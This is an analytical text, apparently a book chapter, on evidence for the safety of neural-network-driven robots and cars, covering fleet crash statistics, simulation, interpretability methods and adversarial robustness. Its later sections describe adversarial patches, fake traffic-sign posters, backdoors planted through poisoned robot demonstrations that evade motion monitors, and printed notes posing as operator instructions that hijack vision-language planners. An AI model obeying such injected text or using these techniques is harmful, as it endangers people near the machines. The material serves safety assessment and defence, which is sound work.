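A large enough fleet can drive the required miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. The table compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

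| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be chance, but an unfair comparison could still produce them. Waymo builds the human baseline from police crash records and official mileage figures for the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are.

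For injury crashes, Waymo's human baseline includes an estimate of those never reported to the police, about 32% of the total. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, which probably favours the human drivers. The baseline also doesn't account for the time of day.

*Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles up to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But Waymo's figures also show 82% fewer crashes that set off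 an airbag in any vehicle, and the airbags in its cars work even when the cars are empty.

Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers on these streets. But the human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating that average doesn't by itself make a car safe.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo doesn't report them separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, which suggests about six in 271 million miles. If all three of Waymo's most serious crashes were fatal, a fleet with the human rate would still have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

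Deaths may fall in proportion to serious injuries, since many of the causes are the same, but the ratio of deaths to injuries could be different for automated cars. A human driver who sees a pedestrian late usually brakes, while an automated car that fails to recognise the danger may hit them at or near full speed, as one did in Tempe.

Counting events that happen more often than the harm gives faster answers, but only if those events are closely related to it. Developers used to report disengagements, when a human supervisor takes over from the car. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn against treating a fall in disengagements as a sign of safety. As a car improves, its supervisors may trust it more and pay less attention, and so fail to take over when they should.

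Waymo's experience shows that fleet testing can work for targets like the warehouse robot's. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, its cars have driven for about 14 million hours, which is more than enough to test for one failure in a million hours. Testing for one failure in a billion hours would take 200 times as much driving as they have done. Waymo also had to carry passengers among other road users to collect most of this evidence. It describes the data as a check on past safety decisions, and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is ready.

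### Software updates and new cities

Waymo's cars haven't run the same software for all 271 million miles. The company combines the results of all its versions, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. The record is therefore better evidence of how well Waymo develops and releases software than of how safe the current version is. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, it would cause only about one extra serious crash every 90 million miles, so the problem could take months to show up in the statistics.

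Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a car's earlier miles count as evidence of safety after its developers update it or move it to another city. In their example, the car has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. After the change, the developers have to show this again.

| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles without a death |
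|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one adds more than a quarter of the original test. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more test miles than the original did. This apparent paradox arises because the original car started with 90% confidence that it met the engineering goal, while the assessor knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old one. The developers could avoid this by justifying the same 90% confidence for the new version directly.

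Waymo's results in different cities are some evidence that its performance carries over to new places. Its rate of injury crashes is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, although the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. But none of these cities gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their own results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

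The warehouse robot's developers face the same problem on a smaller scale. If they retrain the network six months into their year of testing, they cannot count the earlier hours in full unless they are certain the new network is no worse.

### Simulation and accelerated testing

Simulated miles cost little and put nobody at risk, and Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion of them by 2020. If simulated miles counted as much as real ones, 10 billion without a death would show that the cars were about 36 times safer than human drivers.

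Simulation can also use importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for this when estimating the collision rate. Suppose that once in 10,000 trips down an aisle, someone steps out from behind a rack less than a metre ahead of the robot. A simulator can make this happen on every second trip, which is 5,000 times as often, and count each resulting collision as 1/5,000 of a collision. If 50 of 10,000 simulated trips end in a collision, the estimated rate is one in a million trips. Ordinary testing would need about 3 million trips without a collision to show that the rate is no higher than that.

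The estimate assumes that someone steps out once in 10,000 trips. If it happens once in 1,000, the collision rate is ten times higher than estimated, and the developers can't discover the mistake by running more simulations. They have to measure how often people step out by watching real aisles, where it rarely happens.

The simulated robot and its surroundings also have to behave like the real ones. He and his colleagues separate conditions that the machine doesn't affect, such as the weather, from those that it does. Developers can take the first kind from recordings, but the second kind is harder. Warehouse workers, for example, may learn that the robot always stops and start to walk closer in front of it, and recordings made before the robot arrived wouldn't show this. Simulated camera images are another source of error, since a network may detect a person more easily in a clean computer-generated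 picture than in a dim, slightly blurred one. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash avoided this problem by assuming perfect sensors, so they tested the braking but not the detection.

Developers can check a simulator by staging the same encounters in simulation and in reality, for example with a dummy on a rail, and comparing the results. This works best for situations that are easy to stage. The strangest and most dangerous ones may have no real results to compare with. Simulation without failures is therefore more useful as part of the case for a prior, one of the roles Zhao and colleagues give it, than as a substitute for hours of operation.

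Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software driving one of the cars. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software wouldn't repeat most of those drivers' mistakes, but human crashes don't include the ones that only a machine would cause.

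## Interpretability: why the network's design cannot be read or traced

Engineers accept airliner software without a billion hours of testing largely because people can read it and inspect its design for mistakes. Assessors have well-established methods for inspecting ordinary code, but almost none of these work on a neural network's weights.

### What engineers get from readable code

For the robot's bumper program, engineers link the requirement "cut motor power" to the lines of code that carry it out, and check the links in both directions. This reveals any requirement that has no code, and any code that may be dangerous because it does something nobody asked for. Other engineers then read the code and can object to a particular line.

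Coverage measures check the tests. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and see which parts of the code the tests never reached. Suppose the central line of the bumper program is:

if bumper_open and not service_mode: cut_motor_power()

One test opens the bumper switch and confirms that the power goes off, and another leaves it closed and confirms that the power stays on. Together they run every line (statement coverage) and make the "if" condition true in one test and false in the other (decision coverage). Neither test reveals that the bumper does nothing in service mode.

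For the most critical airborne software, DO-178C also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, so at least one test must run with service mode on. No requirement mentions service mode, so the engineers must either justify it or delete it. Coverage can therefore expose unintended behaviour even if nobody suspected it.

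### Why this fails for learned weights

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for aircraft equipment, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence. It compared the existing standards with the way developers build learned systems, and published the result as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (April 2021), known as the Statement of Concerns. A later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarises the mismatch between them. The existing standards assume that people design software for other people to understand and audit, and that its source code can be traced to functional requirements. But a learned model gets its detailed design from data, and people can't directly understand that design or trace it to what the aircraft needs.

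Suppose a robot must detect kneeling people. Training spreads what the network learns about kneeling over many weights, and the same weights help it recognise boxes, racks and standing people. Nobody can identify which weights implement the requirement. Reviewers also cannot trace a weight back to a requirement, because no single weight has a purpose they could compare with the list of requirements.

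Structural coverage fails less obviously, because a network can get a perfect score after very little testing. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, points out that one test case can give 100% coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

The four-neuron network from the first section shows how this happens. A program can compute its output with one short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative totals with zero. The input (1, 2) gives two positive totals and two negative ones, so this one test runs every line and takes both branches of the only decision. The test would probably achieve the same coverage with random weights, because coverage measures how much of the code runs, and what the network has learned is in its weights.

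If the robot's network has learned to detect orange vests instead of people, its reliance on vests is comparable to the forgotten service mode. But no specific line of code produces this behaviour, so a coverage tool cannot report it as untested.

Developers can still trace the data and the training process. Under guidance from EASA, they document how they produced each version of a model, from the raw data to the final weights. These records would show an assessor that the training set contained only 50 images of kneeling people, or that everyone in it wore a vest, but not what the network learned from the images.

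### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage. It measures the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. Unlike full code coverage, full neuron coverage is hard to reach on a real network. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, together activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. Huang and colleagues describe the intuition that higher coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, which should leave fewer undiscovered faults.

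The four-neuron network gives a reason to doubt neuron coverage. With a threshold of zero, the input (1, 2) activates two of the four neurons, and the input (2, 0) activates all of them. One test can therefore achieve full coverage without showing how the network handles other inputs. Testing every combination of active and inactive neurons would be more thorough, but 1,000 neurons have up to 2^1,000 combinations.

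Experiments have mostly confirmed the doubt. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its result in its title. Yan and colleagues found that choosing tests to raise coverage uncovered fewer defects than using the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to make an error more likely. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and reached the same conclusion. According to *D-Score* (2023), other evaluations found that test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects and contained images that were less natural.

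Coverage-driven tests have some value because they find different defects from gradient methods. Retraining a network on the failures found by gradient methods did not repair the ones found by coverage methods. Researchers have also developed stricter coverage measures, including a version of MC/DC for neurons. But *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that it is still not well understood which of these measures, if any, can show that a network has been tested enough.

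An untested line of code matters because somebody wrote it for a reason that can be checked. An inactive neuron has no stated purpose, so activating it with a strange image doesn't fill a similar gap in the testing.

### Heatmaps

If nobody can read a network's weights directly, a tool might translate them into an explanation. That explanation is a new claim about the network, and it can be wrong. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the network relies on.

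The most familiar tool for images is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that mattered most to the output. Many methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the score for "person" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. In the four-neuron network, the first output at the input (1, 2) equals x₁ + x₂, so the gradient is 1 for both x₁ and x₂. At (2, 0), different neurons are active and the output equals 4x₁ − 2x₂, so raising x₂ lowers the output. Both explanations are exact, but each holds only for inputs near the one it was computed at.

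Some popular methods explain very little on real images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal. A second check compares the trained network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that were insensitive to the network's weights and training data. Their maps can look convincing because they trace the outlines in the picture, as a simple edge detector would.

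*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the random-weights check depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check, and its maps highlighted the relevant object. A method that fails the original check may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing is not proof that a map is right, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

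Another approach is to check whether the map highlights the person. This can mislead because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains, people can label where an object is but not which evidence a network used. For the network that learned orange vests, a map centred on the worker's chest would be faithful, but it would also match what a developer would expect from a network that had learned to recognise people.

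Deletion tests avoid this problem. The developer covers the highest-rated pixels first and watches how quickly the score falls. But a grey square in the middle of an aisle is an unfamiliar input, and the score may fall for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that results also depend on the size of the covered patches and what replaces them. It cites a benchmark in which Hooker and colleagues deleted the highest-rated pixels and then retrained the network, so that the gaps were no longer unfamiliar. In that benchmark, several heatmap methods did little better than ranking pixels at random.

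A heatmap can be evidence that a network has a particular fault. If it highlights the floor markings, the developers can repaint the floor and see whether detection changes. However, sensible-looking heatmaps don't support the claim that the network has no shortcuts.

### Explanations in terms of concepts

A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not whether the network responded to the vest's colour or to the shape of a shoulder. Concept-based methods try to determine which. The developer collects images with and without a concept, such as "red", and then, without changing the network, trains a small linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise the concept from the values in one of the network's layers.

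Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose combining such probes into rules that a computer can check. For example, if the probes detect "red" and "octagonal", the network should output "stop sign". A similar rule for the robot might be that a head above a pair of shoulders implies a person. An assessor could then search for images on which the network breaks these rules, including some where its final answer is correct. The position paper reports no experiments, and it notes that small deliberate changes to an image can mislead concept-based tools too.

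Even an accurate probe shows only that information about the concept is present in the network, not that the network uses it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives an example from vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In more than 99% of cases, probes correctly identified the type of instruction a model had received. Yet when the researchers told one model, π0.5, not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. The models mainly used the instruction when the scene alone didn't make the goal clear.

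Concept rules can support only the claim that the network's answers agreed with certain concepts on the images tested. To show that the network relies on a concept, developers have to change the concept inside the network or in the image and see whether the output changes.

### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that creating separate explanations for black-box models is misdirected. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and users can't tell which. She instead recommends building models that people can understand.

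Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. There is good evidence for her view when the data comes in tables. In her best-known example, a few rules about a defendant's age and criminal record predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. But a pixel doesn't have a ready-made meaning the way a defendant's age does, so a short list of rules about pixels won't detect a person in an image.

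For images, Rudin and her colleagues built a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures it has learned as typical examples. In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), they tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of conventional networks with the same basic design, and for some designs it was higher. That is a respectable result for identifying birds, but if a robot that now misses 1% of people lost 3.5 points of accuracy, it would miss 4.5% of them.

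The explanation also depends on how the network measures similarity. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) made such a network match a bird's head to another bird's stomach by changing the picture very slightly. The explanation is faithful because the comparison is part of the network's calculation, but the learned features it compares are still unreadable.

Other networks are designed to show only which parts of an image affected the output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one whose output is a sum of contributions from separate patches, so its heatmap comes directly from the calculation. The heatmap changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights, as a faithful one should. This supports a claim about which patches counted, but not about what the network recognised in them.

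### Features and circuits inside the network

The most ambitious approach is to reverse-engineer the trained network by finding its features (the things it represents) and the circuits that connect them to its outputs. If this worked completely, an assessor could trace a requirement through the network almost as they would through code.

Single neurons are the wrong place to start because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call the cause superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons. Since about 2023, the main tool for separating them has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the values in one layer as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero:

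features = ReLU(W × layer values + b)

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The first part of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding the original values from the list. The second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Ideally, each remaining feature corresponds to something a person can name.

Sparse autoencoders have worked well enough in vision networks to be useful. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tested them on several kinds of network and found interpretable features, some of which could be used to steer an image generator's output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an explanation should be understandable, testable by controlled experiment, and precise enough to let people change the model's behaviour,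 which is a higher standard than most heatmaps have had to meet.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, applied such a standard to robot arms. They fixed a list of possible names in advance, such as "gripper closing next". A feature kept its name only if, on runs not used to choose it, the name was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active. For movement features, they also held the feature at a high value while a simulated robot worked. In a model called OpenVLA, this had the expected effect for 12 of 14 movements, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%.

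In π0.5, the same test moved the arm along the expected axis but in the wrong direction. Steps in the named direction fell from 36% to 6%. The researchers attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions and consider the name correct, but an assessor who predicted the effect from the name would have expected the opposite movement.

The named features were good at detecting failures in simulation. For π0.5, a failed run scored as more suspicious than a successful one 99% of the time. This was slightly better than a monitor that used all the layer's raw values, and there were half as many false alarms. The features were much less useful for identifying what had gone wrong. The written diagnosis gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and in 3 of 8 on a physical robot. The researchers attribute this to the list of concepts, which didn't distinguish the types of failure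 well enough.

Working at the level of circuits, Grant and colleagues recorded the activity in part of a model during one task, then inserted it while the model was looking at a different scene and had a different task. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5 followed the path from the first task. In tests with a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. When they inserted the recorded activity, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air, or on another block if one was there.

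This is strong evidence that the part of the model that generates movements holds fixed positions in space, rather than an instruction such as "go to the cup". That would have been hard to learn by watching the robot succeed. The experiment doesn't show that the robot normally ignores where things are, because the unmodified model did go to the moved object. The results also varied between models, and in SmolVLA the inserted activity prevailed only 52% of the time.

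Their other results show that this reading is far from complete. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the cases tested, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. A suspicious feature may therefore be part of a problem even if removing it changes nothing. In another test, the researchers replaced the activity in π0.5 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of averaged values. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variation but left out information the robot needed, and the robot's success rate fell from 90% to 3%. Keeping the values for each part of the movement separate avoided most of the damage.

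Researchers also disagree about how general the features are. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) separates general features, which recur across many situations, from memorised ones, which respond to one object or a fragment of a single run. Swann and colleagues found that fewer than one in 200 features in OpenVLA were general. Ahmed and colleagues think this resulted from how Swann's team built its autoencoder, and the names they gave their own features held up on a task they had kept back. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions against assuming that a robot's network contains cleanly separated concepts.

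Feature analysis can now support claims that a particular feature influences a particular movement under certain conditions. An assessor would also need to know that no unexamined feature makes the robot ignore a person, and none of these methods shows that.

### Four uses of an explanation

How much these limits matter depends on what the explanation is for.

| Use | Question about the robot | What happens if the explanation is wrong |
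|---|---|---|
| Debugging | What should we change in the training data? | The change doesn't help, and new tests show this |
| Approval | Could the network ignore a person in conditions we haven't tested? | A dangerous robot may go into service |
| Operation | Should someone intervene now? | The operator trusts the robot when they shouldn't, or stops it needlessly |
| Accident investigation | Why didn't it stop? | The fix leaves the real cause in place, unless investigators test the explanation |

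EASA divides explanations by audience. "Development and post-operations" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want detail about the model's inner workings. "Operational" explainability is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to know whether to act on an output. EASA's guidance lists heatmaps among the possible methods for the first group. EASA also acknowledges that a carefully controlled training process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough.

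Current methods are most useful for debugging, where a good explanation can save weeks and engineers can discard a wrong one with little harm. Approval is the hardest use. One of EASA's goals for explanations is to help show that a network has no unintended behaviour, as coverage does for the bumper program. Explanations are valuable when they help engineers find such behaviour, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exists, because the methods miss so much.

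For operators, a simple, timely message is often more useful than a detailed one. EASA says that explaining a decision as it happens may have no benefit in a time-critical situation, and that users can learn beforehand how a system tends to behave. Someone standing two metres in front of the warehouse robot has just over a second to react, so a light showing whether the robot has detected them would help, but a heatmap wouldn't.

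Investigators have more time, and they can experiment. EASA wants developers to record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. Since the robot's weights are frozen, an investigator can run the recorded images through the same network again. The investigator can then edit the images to brighten the aisle or add a vest, and see whether the network detects the person, without having to understand the weights.

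Investigators need the recording to include the right information. In Tempe, the NTSB could separate the unstable classification from the discarded movement history because Uber's software had distinct parts that output an object's type, position and predicted path. A single network that turns images directly into movements has no such intermediate outputs. Ahmed and colleagues' named features could supply something similar. In one of their examples, a gripper closes too early, and the features indicate whether the model misjudged the position or decided to close before it got there. But the diagnoses were often wrong, so investigators would have to treat the features as a source of hypotheses.

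### Is understanding necessary?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that reliable performance can be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still use lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it helps. Many plausible medical theories have also turned out to be wrong. London therefore wants regulators to require careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific task, and to limit its use to that task.

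The heatmap experiments support part of his case. Engineers can be misled by convincing pictures, just as doctors have been misled by convincing mechanisms. A network with a good test record would be safer than one with worse results and attractive heatmaps. The SAE and EUROCAE committee's draft standard similarly treats safety in machine learning as a matter of meeting performance thresholds.

But the argument works only if we can measure the performance that matters. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the 3/T rule shows only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Medicine accepts this partly because patients may benefit from the drug, and doctors can watch for rarer harms after approval. A warehouse worker gets no comparable benefit from being near a robot whose rare failures are unknown, and usually hasn't been asked to accept the risk.

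London's standard is sufficient for many of the robot's tasks. If a network chooses which aisle to use, its mistakes are frequent and minor enough to count. Testing a large fleet could still provide enough evidence for the stop function, but not for the aviation target, where engineers have depended most on reading the design.

Requiring explanations doesn't fill this gap, because their error rates are far higher than the failure rates in question. The SAE and EUROCAE committee instead limits the first issue of its standard to systems below the two highest aviation assurance levels. More critical functions would need evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting the network's weights, such as a mathematical proof about its outputs.

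## Inputs manipulated to cause errors

The failures described so far were accidental. But someone who wants the warehouse robot to miss a person can search for an input that makes its network output "no person". An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose, often slightly, so that a network gets it wrong.

### How small changes add up

The search is an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with an image x and its correct label y, sets a limit ε on how far any pixel value may move, and looks for the change δ that raises the network's loss the most:

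maximise loss(x + δ, y), where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε

An attacker with a copy of the network can adjust an image's pixels to increase the loss, using the same calculus that training uses to adjust the weights and reduce it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as robust at an image if no change within a given limit alters its answer. One successful attack within that limit shows that the network is not robust at that image, but failed attacks cannot prove that it is, however many are tried.

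Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a single weighted sum to show why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the sum has 10,000 inputs and the average weight has a size of 0.01. The attacker raises each input by 0.01 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 if its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the output in the same direction, and together they shift it by:

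0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1

A shift of 1 can easily change the answer. Random input changes of the same size as the attacker's mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, they typically shift the output by 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, which is 100 times less. For the 921,600 inputs of the robot's camera image, the attacker's changes would typically shift the output 960 times as much as random ones.

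This is why adversarial examples take little computation to produce but rarely occur by accident, and why tests with noisy images reveal little about them. In one experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits, visibly but not enough to stop people reading them. The network got 89% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 98%. After training with random noise of a similar size, the error rate was still between 86% and 90%.

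The weighted sum doesn't fully explain what happens in deep networks. It assumes that a network behaves linearly between an image and its altered copy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

Keeping a network's weights secret gives only partial protection. The same altered image often fools several networks, even if they have different designs and training data, so an attacker can prepare it using a substitute network. For the same reason, an image that fools one network in the robot may also fool a second.

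### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while they train it. The method has two nested steps:

minimise over the weights: the average over training images of [the maximum of loss(x + δ, y) over all permitted δ]

The inner step searches for the change to each image that most increases the loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. Developers can only approximate the inner step, so a network may resist the attacks used in training and still fail against stronger attacks.

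Many early defences worked against known attacks but were weakened by stronger or better-tuned ones, a pattern that Brau and colleagues describe as common. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* now tests networks with a standard set of four attacks. When researchers applied this set to published defences, almost all were less robust than their designers had reported. Nearly all ordinary networks fall below 10% accuracy under these attacks, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025).

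*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network on each of three benchmarks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories. A limit of 8/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8.

| Benchmark and limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
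|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. Part of the accuracy gap on unaltered images exists because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. Adversarially trained networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark.

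That loss of accuracy on ordinary images matters because the robot processes them all day and may never encounter an attacker. Suppose adversarial training raised the robot's rate of missing people from 1% to 2% on ordinary images and lowered it from 90% to 25% under attack. The robot would miss fewer people overall only if more than about 1.5% of its encounters involved an attacker.

### Signs, patches, clothing and light

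An attacker in a warehouse or on a street usually can't edit the camera's pixels, so they have to print a pattern or shine a light that still causes errors when the distance, viewing angle and lighting change.

Most of the evidence concerns traffic signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks on research networks, with success rates of 61% to 99%. They then tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four commercial car models. 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute network had no effect. The overall success rate was 7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers.

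One likely reason is that commercial cars remember a sign until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign has to work every time the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign needs to work only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time on each chance has only a 35% chance of hiding it on all ten. A fake sign that the network recognises 10% of the time has a 65% chance of fooling the car at least once. Some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less when Wang and colleagues took the car's memory into account, even if the attacker knew everything about the network.

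Fake signs have since worked much better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble logos or street art but that networks recognise as traffic signs. They filmed the posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Across all distances, angles and lighting conditions, the network recognised the intended sign in 83% of video frames. The fake stop sign's success rate fell from 85% in sunshine to 48% at night, while the fake speed limit sign's stayed above 96%.

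One detector recognised the fake stop sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames beyond 25 metres, while another recognised it in every frame at all distances. In drive-by tests, the posters fooled two commercial sign recognition systems 97% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also tested the fake stop sign on a complete driving system in simulation. The car stopped in all ten runs, but it never stopped for older versions of the attack because it recognised those signs too late to react. The posters were imperfectly disguised, as about a fifth of 121 participants thought they showed a real sign and fewer than half thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

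Clothing is more relevant to the warehouse robot. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern on a shirt to hide the wearer from a person detector. The pattern worked 57% of the time when they filmed people wearing the shirt, compared with 74% in digital tests. The detector is now old, so this figure may not apply to a current one. Attackers can also use light, which leaves no trace once they switch it off. In *SLAP* (2021), Lovisotto and colleagues projected patterns onto stop signs and fooled networks up to 99% of the time, but only when the surroundings weren't bright.

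### Tampered training data

An attacker can also interfere before the robot is built, by adding altered examples to the training data. The network may then learn a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Test results stay good because the test data don't contain the trigger.

Robots that learn from demonstrations are vulnerable to altered training data because their demonstrations come from many places. One widely used collection combines about a million from 21 institutions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks in which altering a small fraction of the demonstrations is enough to make a robot err when a trigger is present. In one attack, the trigger is an ordinary object in the robot's view. In another, it is the position of the robot's joints when it starts a task, so nothing in the scene looks unusual.

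Many of these models plan several movements from a single image, and the robot carries them out before the model processes another. Other attacks use a backdoor to divert the arm during this interval, and can do so smoothly enough to evade a monitor that looks for abrupt movements.

Attackers can also exploit synthetic data. Developers can use a world model, a network that generates video of what might happen next, to produce demonstrations without recording them. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes how altered input images can make such a model generate dangerous demonstrations even when the written request is safe.

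The data records that EASA asks for would help developers find every model trained on data from a compromised source. The records wouldn't show which examples someone had altered unless developers could compare those examples with trusted originals.

### Text that a robot treats as an instruction

Many newer robots use a vision-language model to plan their actions, or a vision-language-action model to control their movements directly. These models can read text, so a printed note in view may affect what the robot does. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text as a command when it should treat it as information.

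*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested three planners released in 2024 and 2025. Each planner received a photograph of fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, and had to choose an item and a basket. A note on the table was meant to change that choice. The planners also gave brief reasons, so the researchers could count how often the planners mentioned the note and how often they then followed it.

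| Planner | Mentioned the note | Followed it, if mentioned | Overall success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 77% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24% | 21% | 5% |

The last column is approximately the product of the other two, so an attack can fail either because the planner misses the note or because it reads the note but does not follow it. Only the second is a reliable defence, because a planner that reads better will miss fewer notes.

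Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but those presented as coming from the operator, the system or a safety procedure worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the task was worded. Stating the sorting rule made two of the planners more vulnerable, apparently because it gave the notes a rule to replace. The tests used still images and did not involve a moving arm.

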